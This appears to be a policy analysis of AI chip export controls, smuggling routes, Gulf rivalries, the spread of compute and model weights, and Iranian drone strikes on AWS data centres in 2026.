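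Hostility towards the buyer does not stop leaks either. Taiwan has more reason than anyone to keep chips from China, yet TSMC made large numbers of AI processors that ended up with Huawei. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that Huawei obtained them through a shell company that TSMC had not examined closely. A Canadian laboratory discovered the leak when it took apart a Huawei processor and found TSMC's work inside. Fortune (2026) reports that Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, paid a $252 million penalty for shipping equipment to China through its South Korean subsidiary, a case unrelated to South Korea's quarrels with Japan.

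### How many chips get through

No government publishes a figure for smuggled chips, and the best-known estimate is very uncertain. It comes from a 2025 CNAS report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who started from reported cases and allowed for unreported trade. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

In July 2025, the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and people in the trade that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. At the Chinese prices Introl gives, $1 billion buys 16,000 to 19,000 chips, or about 70,000 a year if that pace held. At American prices, the alleged New York scheme comes to some 60,000 to 70,000 chips over roughly two years. Both figures fall inside the CNAS range and below its median, as expected, since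 neither covers the whole trade.

These numbers now look small beside the legal trade. In the six months from December 2025, Nvidia and AMD asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese groups, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,868 of them, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). That is about six times the CNAS median for a year's smuggling. The number delivered may be much lower, because Beijing has at times discouraged its companies from buying American chips.

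If Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 had diverted all 70,000 Blackwell chips that Washington authorised for them in November 2025, the total would have been 8% of the number BIS approved for direct sale to China, though Blackwell chips are more powerful. Policing the Gulf therefore matters mainly for the newest chips and for users whom Washington would still refuse.

The Pentagon believed that some of the approved Chinese buyers had links to the Chinese military. If Washington asks the UAE to turn away a Chinese tenant, Emirati officials can now point this out. The argument is awkward for Washington whether or not the UAE has any quarrel with its neighbours.

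### Who checks

An end-use check is a visit by officials to confirm that an exported item is where the licence says it is and is used as the licence allows. BIS made around 1,500 of these checks in 2023, across all controlled goods worldwide. It then had about a dozen Export Control Officers abroad, and one in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The administration has since asked Congress for a much larger enforcement budget.

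More visits would help only if inspectors looked inside the machines. The Standard's *US indicts Megaspeed intermediary in Chinese Nvidia chip scam* reports that the conspirators in the New York case allegedly set out non-working "dummy" servers to satisfy American inspections after the real ones had gone to China. Counting cabinets would not reveal this, but if one server in twenty is fake, an inspector who tests sixty at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, however big the hall.

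A verification visit can show only where chips are that day. Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and runs them in rented data centres. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that officials had made routine verification visits to those sites. The Malaysian trade ministry says it never cleared either company and is now working with customs to find out whether chips left the country afterwards.

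Inspectors need the host government's consent, so rivalry between members could weaken inspections. A government that expects a report to reach its rival has a reason to delay the visit or limit what the inspector sees. In the known cases, though, inspections failed for other reasons. The Commerce Department had too few people, and the alleged smugglers had spare cabinets with which to mislead inspectors.

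### Renting instead of buying

*The Wall Street Journal* described two cases of remote access in 2025. In one, a Chinese AI company gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia through a local telecoms operator that had bought them. In the other, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives and trained models on rented servers there. American rules probably allowed both, because they mostly govern shipments rather than rentals.

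Egan worries more about remote access to chips in the Gulf than about smuggling. She thinks inspections can manage smuggling "pretty well", but a forbidden user can rent chips through a shell company, and cloud providers at the time had no legal duty to check in any depth who their customers were. Providers abroad are even further from American supervision. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export controls.

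The Gulf sites do have safeguards. Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), who visited one in the UAE, told The Cipher Brief that many of its security controls were robust. Chinese nationals are barred from many of these buildings, and American cloud companies were to operate about 80% of the capacity going to the UAE. The entry ban does not stop customers from using the chips remotely, so most of the protection depends on those American companies checking their customers.

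A hostile neighbour can watch a port for smuggled chips, but it cannot see who is renting chips remotely unless it hacks the data centre's operator or recruits someone inside. If controls on hardware push forbidden users towards renting, rivals will have less evidence to report.

The known rentals also show no sign of rivalry. Indonesia and Malaysia had spare capacity or wanted the business, Chinese companies needed chips, and the law did not rule out a deal.

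### G42 and Huawei

The strongest allegation about a Gulf company involves G42, an approved owner, but it is not about chips. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The technology reportedly included software for improving the missiles' flight. Middle East Eye notes that the account rests on two sources. The reporting did not establish that anyone broke a law or that G42 knew how China would use the technology.

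Huawei had supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment, according to Fortune (2023), and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised in December 2023 to phase out such purchases. Xiao told the *Financial Times*, "We cannot work with both sides." A month later the Republican chair of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade curbs on G42 over alleged links to Chinese military companies and intelligence services. G42 replied that it "categorically denies" the claims, according to GPS Daily's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties*.

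The American government has responded by drawing G42 closer. Fortune (2024) reports that in June 2024 a White House technology adviser, Tarun Chhabra, called Microsoft's investment in the company a "positive development" because it had pushed Huawei out. Less than six weeks after the missile story, Commerce authorised G42's 35,000 chips, and in July 2026 it exempted the company from licences. Before the story appeared, the Emirati government had made a general commitment in the May 2025 agreement to "stringent measures to prevent diversion and ensure controlled access to technology", according to the White House.

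The allegation, if true, would fit Chhabra's view and the critics' view equally well. The alleged transfer took place by 2022, when Washington had asked little of G42, and G42 broke with Huawei after Washington began to press it. Critics can answer that a company that passed on sensitive technology once may do so again, and that Washington rewarded G42 before establishing what had happened. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, stresses G42's closeness to the Emirati state.

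According to the same brief, Pakistan may have used one of the missiles, the PL-15, against India in May 2025. India is one of the UAE's closest partners, and both have since joined Pax Silica, so a leak through one member may have armed another member's enemy. But nobody has suggested that Abu Dhabi wished India harm, and the reporting attributes the discovery to American intelligence and doesn't mention a Gulf rival. A company that bought from both superpowers and a government that saw no need to choose between them are enough to explain the leak.

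### What a link would look like

Four kinds of evidence would tie a leak to hostility between members:

- messages or testimony showing that an official let a shipment through, or looked away, because of a quarrel with a neighbour;
- a government refusing a rival's request for customs records while it answers the same request from others;
- more leaks between hostile neighbours than between friendly ones with similar trade and similar profits to be made;
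- a rise in leaks after a rupture such as the Mukalla strike.

Nothing of this kind has surfaced for chips, but it is too early for that to be very reassuring. The New York scheme allegedly began in October 2023, and prosecutors charged the first defendants 29 months later, in March 2026. Washington approved large deliveries to the Gulf only in November 2025. If a Gulf trader diverted some of those chips this year, the case might well not reach court before 2028. The Gulf has also had few chips to divert, which partly explains its clean record.

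Rivalry could most directly cause a leak if members refused to share customs data. If Dubai records a shipment leaving for Riyadh but Riyadh has no record of its arrival, someone has to compare the two sets of records to notice. A feud can also make goods harder to track. When Saudi Arabia and the UAE cut direct trade with Qatar in June 2017, Qatari importers rerouted cargo through Oman and other countries, which added ports and middlemen that a smuggler could have used.

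A patron can partly make up for rivals' reluctance to exchange records by collecting each state's list separately. Singapore and the United States are building a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). Israel and Qatar could each agree to a similar arrangement with the United States more easily than they could agree to exchange records with each other.

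Competition to be the region's trading hub gives governments a motive to check shipments less carefully. Dubai grew rich by moving goods quickly, and BIS has repeatedly blacklisted companies there for supplying Iran and Russia. Saudi Arabia wants some of that trade, and in 2021 it withdrew tariff preferences from goods made in its neighbours' free zones. If Saudi ports advertised fast customs clearance, Dubai's customs officers would come under pressure to match it.

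Malaysia's experience suggests that chip hubs face different pressures from hubs for other goods. Malaysia competes with Singapore for data centres, and in July 2025 it began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. When the Megaspeed affair raised the prospect of new American controls in November 2026, banking executives told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled. A hub that loses the supplier's trust loses the chips, so competition can make a government stricter if that government expects the supplier to act. Dubai's traders in ordinary goods had less to fear because most of their suppliers did not track where the goods went.

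Rivalry is most likely to help chips reach forbidden users through members' ties to China. A state that doubts whether Washington would protect it against another American ally has a reason to keep a second supplier. Qatar has had that reason since the Israeli strike, and Saudi Arabia may have had it when Washington promoted only the UAE. Keeping Huawei's equipment and engineers in the country does not by itself give China access to American chips, but it means that people who might want the chips are nearby. A promise from one company also does not bind the others. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* urges American officials to ask what the Emirati government is doing about Chinese ties at technology companies other than G42.

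Rivalry is one of several reasons for Saudi Arabia and the UAE to keep ties with China. China is the largest trading partner of both countries, and its equipment is often cheaper. Both would probably keep these ties even if they were not rivals. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, warned in late 2024 that American refusals could themselves push Arab states towards China. If a government renewed its Chinese contracts shortly after a neighbour received better terms from Washington, that would be evidence that rivalry played a part.

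Rivals may also falsely accuse each other of leaking chips. In May 2017 hackers planted false quotations from Qatar's emir on the website of the state news agency, and the boycott of Qatar followed within two weeks. American intelligence officials told *The Washington Post* that the UAE had arranged the hack, which the UAE denied. A false claim that a neighbour's data centre serves the Chinese military would be easier to make and harder to disprove.

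Rivals also have a motive to report real leaks, but there is little public evidence so far that they do. The known leaks came to light through an anonymous tip, a laboratory, journalists and the suppliers' own compliance staff, and no rival government has publicly claimed a role in exposing them. However, intelligence services rarely disclose their tips, and the main smuggling routes did not involve the pairs of states most likely to offer them.

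A hypothetical example shows how much weight an American official should give such a tip. Suppose one data centre in ten is leaking, and a hostile neighbour reports 80% of the real leaks but also accuses 40% of the honest sites. Out of a hundred sites, it makes eight true accusations and 36 false ones, so an accusation is right 18% of the time. If a neutral auditor finds the same share of leaks but wrongly accuses only 5% of honest sites, its accusations are right 64% of the time. The neighbour's accusation raises the probability of a leak from 10% to 18%, which is enough to decide where to send an inspector first but far too little to justify cutting off supply.

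## Whether supplying one rival spreads capability to others

A supplier can keep every chip away from forbidden users and still spread capability further than it intended. If Washington gives one ally better terms, that ally's rival has a reason to ask for the same. Any state that builds up computing power can also share or sell what it makes with it. How much this matters depends on which capabilities spread.

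### What can spread

Chips leave a state fairly dependent on its supplier. A state that fell out with Washington could run its existing chips for several years but would get no replacements.

A trained model gives its holder more independence. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in an ordinary computer file. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive, and a single server with eight of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips has enough memory to run it. The developer cannot recall a copy, but the copy won't improve. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) warns that theft of weights from Gulf data centres may become harder to prevent, because the July 2026 rule for the UAE reduced what American officials can see and control there.

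Engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with over 50% in Saudi Arabia and over 90% in Israel. The Jerusalem Post reported in late 2025 that an Israeli outsourcing company planned to move 250 developers to Dubai within a year and 750 within two. The UAE can gain Israeli skills this way without any government approving a transfer, but it could lose them quickly if a war drove foreigners out.

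Finished military systems require the least from a buyer, who needs neither a data centre nor a research team to use them. Turkey's Baykar claims 65% of the world market for unmanned aircraft, according to The Jerusalem Post, and its TB3 drone has flown more than 100 fully autonomous sorties from a Turkish warship. Saudi Arabia signed a large contract for Baykar drones in 2023, and the UAE reportedly bought some in 2022. The buyers still depend on Baykar for parts and munitions, but chip controls hardly affect them, because a drone's software runs on a small onboard processor. The UAE may become a bigger seller itself. Analysts told Breaking Defense (2026) that the July rule should boost Emirati production of advanced drones.

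### How one upgrade leads to another request

The demand for equal treatment works roughly like this:

1. The patron gives one state more chips or a better legal status.
2. The state's rival asks for the same, and cites the patron's own reasons for the upgrade.
3. The patron agrees, refuses, withdraws the upgrade or offers the rival something else.

If the patron agrees to give a rival the same upgrade, another state gains the capability and a third may ask for it. Refusing is safe only if the rival could get little from other suppliers by leaving the arrangement. Withdrawing the original upgrade angers the state that had it and doesn't remove the chips already delivered.

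When the United States gives reasons for supplying one rival, another can cite them to seek the same treatment. According to a Reuters report carried by the Indian news site ThePrint, the Commerce Department justified the UAE's upgrade partly by its trade with the United States and its investments there, worth over $1 trillion. Saudi Arabia has also announced plans to invest $1 trillion in the United States. According to the same report, the UAE is the only country in its new export group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier states coordinate controls on sensitive goods. Before July, American officials could have told Riyadh that the group was for members of those regimes, but they can hardly say so now.

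Washington has also shown that it can take easy access away. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, required licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Within a week Nvidia had halted shipments to the region, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). The four South-East Asian countries lost access together, so none could complain that a neighbour had kept it.

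The November rule did not change the UAE's status, but it still affects G42. A data centre anywhere now needs a licence to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries, even if it received its chips long ago. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get one. This requirement is in part 744 of the export regulations, which still binds approved Emirati recipients, so it restores some of the limits on Chinese remote access that Just Security said had disappeared with the licences. The November rule also deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced worldwide licence requirement.

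### What the neighbours asked for and received

Just Security predicted in July that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would seek an arrangement like the UAE's. Five months later, there is little public sign that any has formally done so. That is only weak evidence that they are content without one, because governments usually negotiate export status in private. Abu Dhabi lobbied for its upgrade for years, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

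Saudi Arabia had the most to ask for, since it still needs chip licences, but it has received no comparable status. It did get a plan, announced in October, for Humain to install about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, and approval in September of a possible sale of F-35s, which the UAE had failed to obtain. Nobody has shown that Washington meant the jets as compensation, and Riyadh had wanted them long before July. Still, the possible sale gave Saudi officials less reason to feel passed over.

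Israel already receives chips without a licence. In early 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Washington to lift the Diffusion Rule's planned limits on Israel. Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* cited sources who said American officials wanted Israeli rules against leaks to China in return. Washington then dropped the limits for everyone. Israel still lacks the UAE's easier access to other sensitive goods. In a 2014 statute, reproduced on CustomsMobile, Congress found that Israel had adopted high standards of export control and told the president to work towards giving it this access, but the UAE received it first, twelve years later. Breaking Defense reported that Israel already had the same status, but Reuters and Semafor say that it does not. The confusion probably arises because Israel belongs to a separate country group with narrower privileges.

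Qatar's most visible response came before the July rule, in December 2025, when it launched a national AI company, Qai, less than three weeks after Washington approved chips for Humain and G42. Qai formed a $20 billion joint venture with the investment firm Brookfield. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, sees the UAE's investments drawing in other Gulf funds, including Kuwait's. Gulf states therefore seem to copy each other's ambitions before any patron grants them anything. But all six Gulf monarchies have national AI strategies and want income to replace oil, so they would probably have built data centres without a rival to copy.

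The clearest case of a patron equalising its terms between rivals is from autumn 2025. Washington's first licences for the UAE that October left out the Emirati firm G42, according to Middle East Eye. Within weeks, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain together, for identical quantities of chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approvals as a regulatory precedent. The sequence fits the demand for equal treatment, but other factors may explain it. The Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington, and Just Security notes that the UAE's national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump and Witkoff families.

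### Announced chips and delivered chips

Hours before Commerce approved its 35,000 chips, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 over three years. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 a year. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, put the G42 deal then under discussion at the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s over its lifetime. At roughly 2.5 H100s to a Blackwell, Humain's 600,000 chips would equal 1.5 million H100s, the top of that range. Humain may have chosen its number to match G42's, or simply to sound impressive.

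The table converts these quantities into electricity and training time. The power figures scale up Just Security's estimate that 35,000 chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre, except for the 84 megawatts, which comes from Humain's own plan. The last column shows how long the chips would take to perform 10^26 operations, the size at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report a training run. It assumes that all the chips are Blackwells working on the same job at 35% of peak speed.

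| Quantity | Chips | Power (megawatts) | Days to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved for each company, November 2025 | 35,000 | 100 | 38 |
| Humain's plan, October 2026 | 27,000 | up to 84 | 49 |
| One year of G42's earlier request | 100,000 | about 290 | 13 |
| Humain's three-year announcement | 600,000 | about 1,700 | 2 |

Even the approved number of chips would let either company attempt to train a very large model in under six weeks. But developers also use a great deal of computing on experiments before the final training run, and neither company has the staff of a leading American laboratory. Beyond 35,000 chips, skill probably limits the two companies' models more than hardware does.

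Extra chips matter more for serving customers. Suppose each chip produces 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. Then 35,000 chips could supply each of Saudi Arabia's 35 million residents with about 86,000 tokens a day, the length of a short novel, and 600,000 chips could supply each with about 1.5 million. That much capacity makes most sense for a country that plans to sell computing power abroad, and Soliman describes the Saudi aim as becoming a regional hub for emerging markets.

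Deliveries have been much smaller than this suggests. Only a "first batch" had reached G42 before the July rule, and nobody has published its size. Humain received some Blackwells in December 2025. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain's October plan covers "around 27,000" chips, with large-scale installation from mid-2027. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. That would leave Humain with about 11,000 chips for everyone else, enough to complete the same training run in four months.

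The Jerusalem Post reported that a planned 500-megawatt site could hold up to 600,000 Blackwells, but at Just Security's ratio of chips to power, it could run only about 175,000. The 2026 war with Iran has slowed construction in the Gulf. Before the war, an average 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months to connect, so a company that won approval in November 2025 might not have had a hall ready by now even without the war.

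A Saudi planner who reacts to the UAE's announcements may be reacting to chips that never arrive. Washington could calm some of the resulting demands by publishing delivery figures, but the companies would object, and the figures would also show the real gaps between the rivals.

### The nuclear agreement with an equal-treatment clause

In a 2009 agreement on nuclear power, the United States promised the UAE terms no less favourable than those it gave any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. American law requires such an agreement before companies can export reactors or fuel. In exchange for those terms, the UAE undertook not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, since both can also yield material for bombs. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement, but it does not gain an automatic right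 to enrich.

Saudi Arabia has refused to make the same promise. Its energy minister said in January 2025 that the kingdom would enrich uranium and sell it. That November, the American and Saudi governments said they had completed negotiations, and in February 2026 the Associated Press reported that a document sent to Congress could allow Saudi enrichment under additional safeguards. A Saudi agreement on those terms would entitle Abu Dhabi to reopen its own agreement.

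The clause presumably made American officials more reluctant to make concessions to Riyadh, because they might have had to offer the UAE the same terms, but they still negotiated. The clause also did not cover gains that a neighbour made by another route. After the 2015 nuclear deal accepted limited enrichment in Iran, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Ed Royce, said the Emirati ambassador had told him that the UAE no longer felt bound by its promise. The UAE nevertheless opened four reactors without enriching any uranium.

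A similar clause for chips would be harder to apply, because licences are confidential and a chip's purpose, unlike an enrichment plant's, cannot be inferred from the hardware. The clause would also not deter a patron that was willing to supply both rivals, and an administration eager to sell chips would see it as a reason to sell more.

### What China can offer instead

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. An Ascend 910C has roughly a third of the performance of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Huawei makes up for this by linking 384 of them in a system called CloudMatrix, which is faster than Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack but uses about four times the power. Gulf states with cheap electricity can afford the extra power.

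Supply has been the bigger obstacle. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for Chinese buyers. Bloomberg reported a month later that Huawei had offered the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand only small quantities of an older Ascend chip, and that the UAE had shown no interest. Huawei has since planned large increases.

Washington also discourages buyers. In May 2025 it warned that using Ascend chips might violate American export controls, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). The same month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project built on Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later.

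China is much stronger in cloud services. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes how Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centres and supplied telecoms networks in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain over nearly a decade. Most of this infrastructure still runs, even where Gulf AI companies have turned to American partners. According to The Jerusalem Post, Chinese suppliers attach no political conditions.

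AI models can spread between countries without any shipment of hardware. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download, and Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has run a DeepSeek model in its own data centre. Even G42, the Gulf company that the US government has favoured most, helped to build K2 Think, a reasoning model released in 2025, on top of Alibaba's Qwen. Refusing to sell chips to Saudi Arabia would not take these models away. But the models do little to widen the gap between rivals, since both sides can download them.

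American officials have considered making states choose between Pax Silica and the rival grouping that China leads. Ginzburg (2026), in *המלחמה הקרה של ה-AI*, summarises a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI in June. The letter would tell them that they cannot belong to both groupings, as Kazakhstan does. The threat is weaker than it sounds, because losing a seat in Pax Silica would hurt a state far less than losing its chip licences.

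One American official told The Jerusalem Post, "If we reject them, we drive them into China's arms." That is plausible for cloud services and ready-made models. But Chinese companies could not have replaced Nvidia in 2025 for training at the scale that Humain and G42 have announced, and a Gulf state that switched to them would have accepted years of inferior supply. The warning becomes more plausible as Huawei's output grows, so the same American refusal could be safe one year and harmful two years later.

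### The case for generous supply

Soliman argues that selling to the Gulf extends American control. If Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar build their data centres around American chips, software and security standards, they need Chinese suppliers less and have more to lose from a dispute with Washington. He calls this "compute-for-alignment". By the same reasoning, two rivals inside the same system would be less likely to build separate capabilities hidden from Washington and each other.

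Turkey's drones support his argument. The United States refused to sell Turkey armed drones, so Turkey developed its own, and Baykar now exports them to dozens of countries, including both sides of several regional rivalries. The American refusal spread the capability further than a sale with conditions might have. The American share of Humain's October plan also supports his argument, because chips in Saudi Arabia that serve an American company add little to what the Saudi state can do alone.

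But Gulf governments have also invested outside the American system. Just Security reports that Abu Dhabi's MGX has put more money into a Paris data centre for the French developer Mistral, and that Saudi Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm. Soliman accepts that the Gulf states could still advance with Beijing's help, though more slowly. Generous American supply may reduce their purchases elsewhere but not end them.

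His argument also concerns the quantity of chips more than the terms of sale. Washington can sell many chips and still license each shipment. G42 promised to phase out Huawei's equipment when it needed American licences, and Just Security finds no new Emirati security commitments in exchange for dropping the licences.

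## Whether compute makes conflict between members more dangerous

Compute could make the next clash between two American partners worse, although AI chips played no part in Israel's strike on Doha or Saudi Arabia's on Mukalla. It could tilt the military balance between the partners, or give one a reason to attack before the other finishes building its data centers. Data centers are also expensive, fragile targets within a rival's range, and Washington might join a fight to protect American property.

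### A military edge from AI

Armed forces use AI to pick out targets in surveillance data, steer drones and break into computer networks. If one of two rivals gets far more compute, it might fight better, and the other might feel less safe.

The best evidence that AI changes how a state in the region fights comes from Israel. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The Associated Press later reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI tools in March 2024 was almost 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want similar abilities, and *Regional competition for AI* (Ragab, 2025) describes their projects to put AI into their defences, including autonomous systems for patrolling the sea.

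But targeting needs few chips. A common object-detection model performs about 260 billion operations on each frame of video. Running it on the feeds from 1,000 drones at ten frames a second would take 2.6 quadrillion operations a second. One Blackwell chip peaks at about 2.5 quadrillion, so three chips running at 35% of peak speed would be enough. A model a hundred times more demanding would need about 300 chips, less than 1% of the 35,000 that Washington approved for Saudi Arabia's Humain. Israel also had years of intercepted calls and aerial footage from Gaza, which no Gulf state could get by importing chips. If rivals already have a few hundred chips each, tens of thousands more would add little to this kind of warfare.

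Cyber operations probably benefit more from large amounts of compute, because an attacker can run many copies of a model at once to search for weaknesses. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that it had detected a Chinese state-backed group using its model Claude against about thirty organisations, and had closed the group's accounts. A government that runs a downloadable model in its own data centre avoids the supplier monitoring it would face if it rented compute.

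Misjudging a rival's compute may be more dangerous than the compute itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. As a result, two governments can each believe they have a good chance of winning, and go to war. The paper is about the United States and China, but Gulf planners have the same difficulty. Ragab cites a count by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that puts Israel first in the region with 55 data centres, ahead of Saudi Arabia with 36 and the UAE with 34. The UAE would rank far ahead of Israel by planned electricity use. Neither ranking measures what an army could do with the computing power.

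### Attacking before a rival is ready

A state launches a preventive attack because it expects to face a stronger opponent later. A government considering one against a data centre would have to believe that the site, once finished, would give its rival a lasting advantage, that the rival could not credibly promise not to use that advantage, that bombing would cause a long delay, and that it could bear the consequences.

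Israel has acted on this reasoning before. In 1981 it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before the Iraqis had loaded the fuel. The United States condemned the raid but delayed delivery of some F-16s by only a few weeks. Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear weapons work in secret.

Data centres are much worse targets for this purpose. A strike is worthwhile only if

q × T × h > C

where q is the chance of success, T is the delay in years, h is the harm the attacker expects to avoid each year, and C is the cost, including the patron's reaction. Take q as 0.8, h as 10 and C as 20, all invented. If the rival needs five years to rebuild, as it might with a reactor, the left side is 40 and the strike pays. A large data centre in the UAE took about 22 months to connect before the war with Iran, so T is roughly two, the left side is 16 and the strike doesn't pay. If the rival can rent replacement servers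 abroad within three months, the left side falls to 2.

An attack on a data centre is also hard to time well. A strike during construction destroys concrete and cooling plant, because the chips arrive last. If the attacker waits for the chips, there may already be copies of the trained models elsewhere.

The problem of making believable promises is also milder between Gulf neighbours than between superpowers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure adversaries who fear that it will use powerful AI to trample them. It concludes that reassurance is hard when adversaries are very confident this will happen, but could be especially effective when they are unsure. Riyadh and Abu Dhabi are surely in the easier position, since neither has much reason to think the other's data centres could destroy it.

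### Does the sabotage argument reach the Gulf?

The best-known argument for attacks on AI projects concerns great powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state.
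2. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back.
3. They could sabotage its project more easily than it could protect it, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres.
4. Each state therefore expects sabotage if it makes a bid for dominance, and this deters it from trying.

Published replies have focused mostly on the third and fourth steps. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that states may not notice when a rival is close to dominance and cannot be sure that sabotage would stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability depends on each side being able to see the other's project and damage it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if large projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

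The first step is contested too. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any lead quickly. In reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the idea by distinguishing superintelligence from ordinary military advantages, which it calls "costly but bearable". It argues that states would accept the risks of sabotage because the alternative is subjection.

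That distinction largely rules out this danger between regional rivals. Neither Humain nor G42 is close to building superintelligence, and a neighbour could bear the advantage either could give its government. Saudi Arabia could damage a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but it couldn't tell from outside what the servers were doing, and much of the hardware it destroyed would be serving American companies and their customers.

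Foreign ownership of computing sites could expose their hosts to attack by countries outside the region. If OpenAI trained its strongest model in Abu Dhabi, the sabotage argument implies that China would have a reason to disrupt the site, however well the UAE got on with its neighbours. The UAE would then be exposed to America's contest with China much as it has been exposed to America's war with Iran.

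### Iran's strikes on data centres

On 1 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed close to an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. This was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to the Uptime Institute, a data-centre certification company cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting, according to status notices copied in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery services failed.

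AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of buildings with separate power supplies, so that one accident cannot shut down the whole region. The Bahrain and UAE regions had three zones each. If each zone had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, independently of the others, the chance of at least two of a region's three zones failing in the same month would be about 3 in 10,000. But an attacker with enough drones can choose to hit two. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, the month of another Iranian strike on an Amazon site there, and the whole region went offline.

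Iran attacked again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded two strikes on a site at Askar and one on a site at Zallaq, according to ICT Business. The Bahraini telecoms company Batelco runs the Askar site, which hosts AWS equipment. Bloomberg examined European satellite images and found damage at both sites but could not establish how much, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. Customers noticed no new outage because AWS had already lost its Bahrain region, according to BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure*.

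| Date in 2026 | Place | Attack | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two AWS sites, UAE | Direct drone hits | Two of three zones offline |
| 1 March | One AWS site, Bahrain | Drone landed nearby | One zone lost power |
| April | Amazon site, Bahrain | Iranian strike | Second zone failed; region offline |
| 18 and 21 July | Askar, Bahrain | Two strikes | No new outage |
| 24 July | Zallaq, Bahrain | One strike | No new outage |

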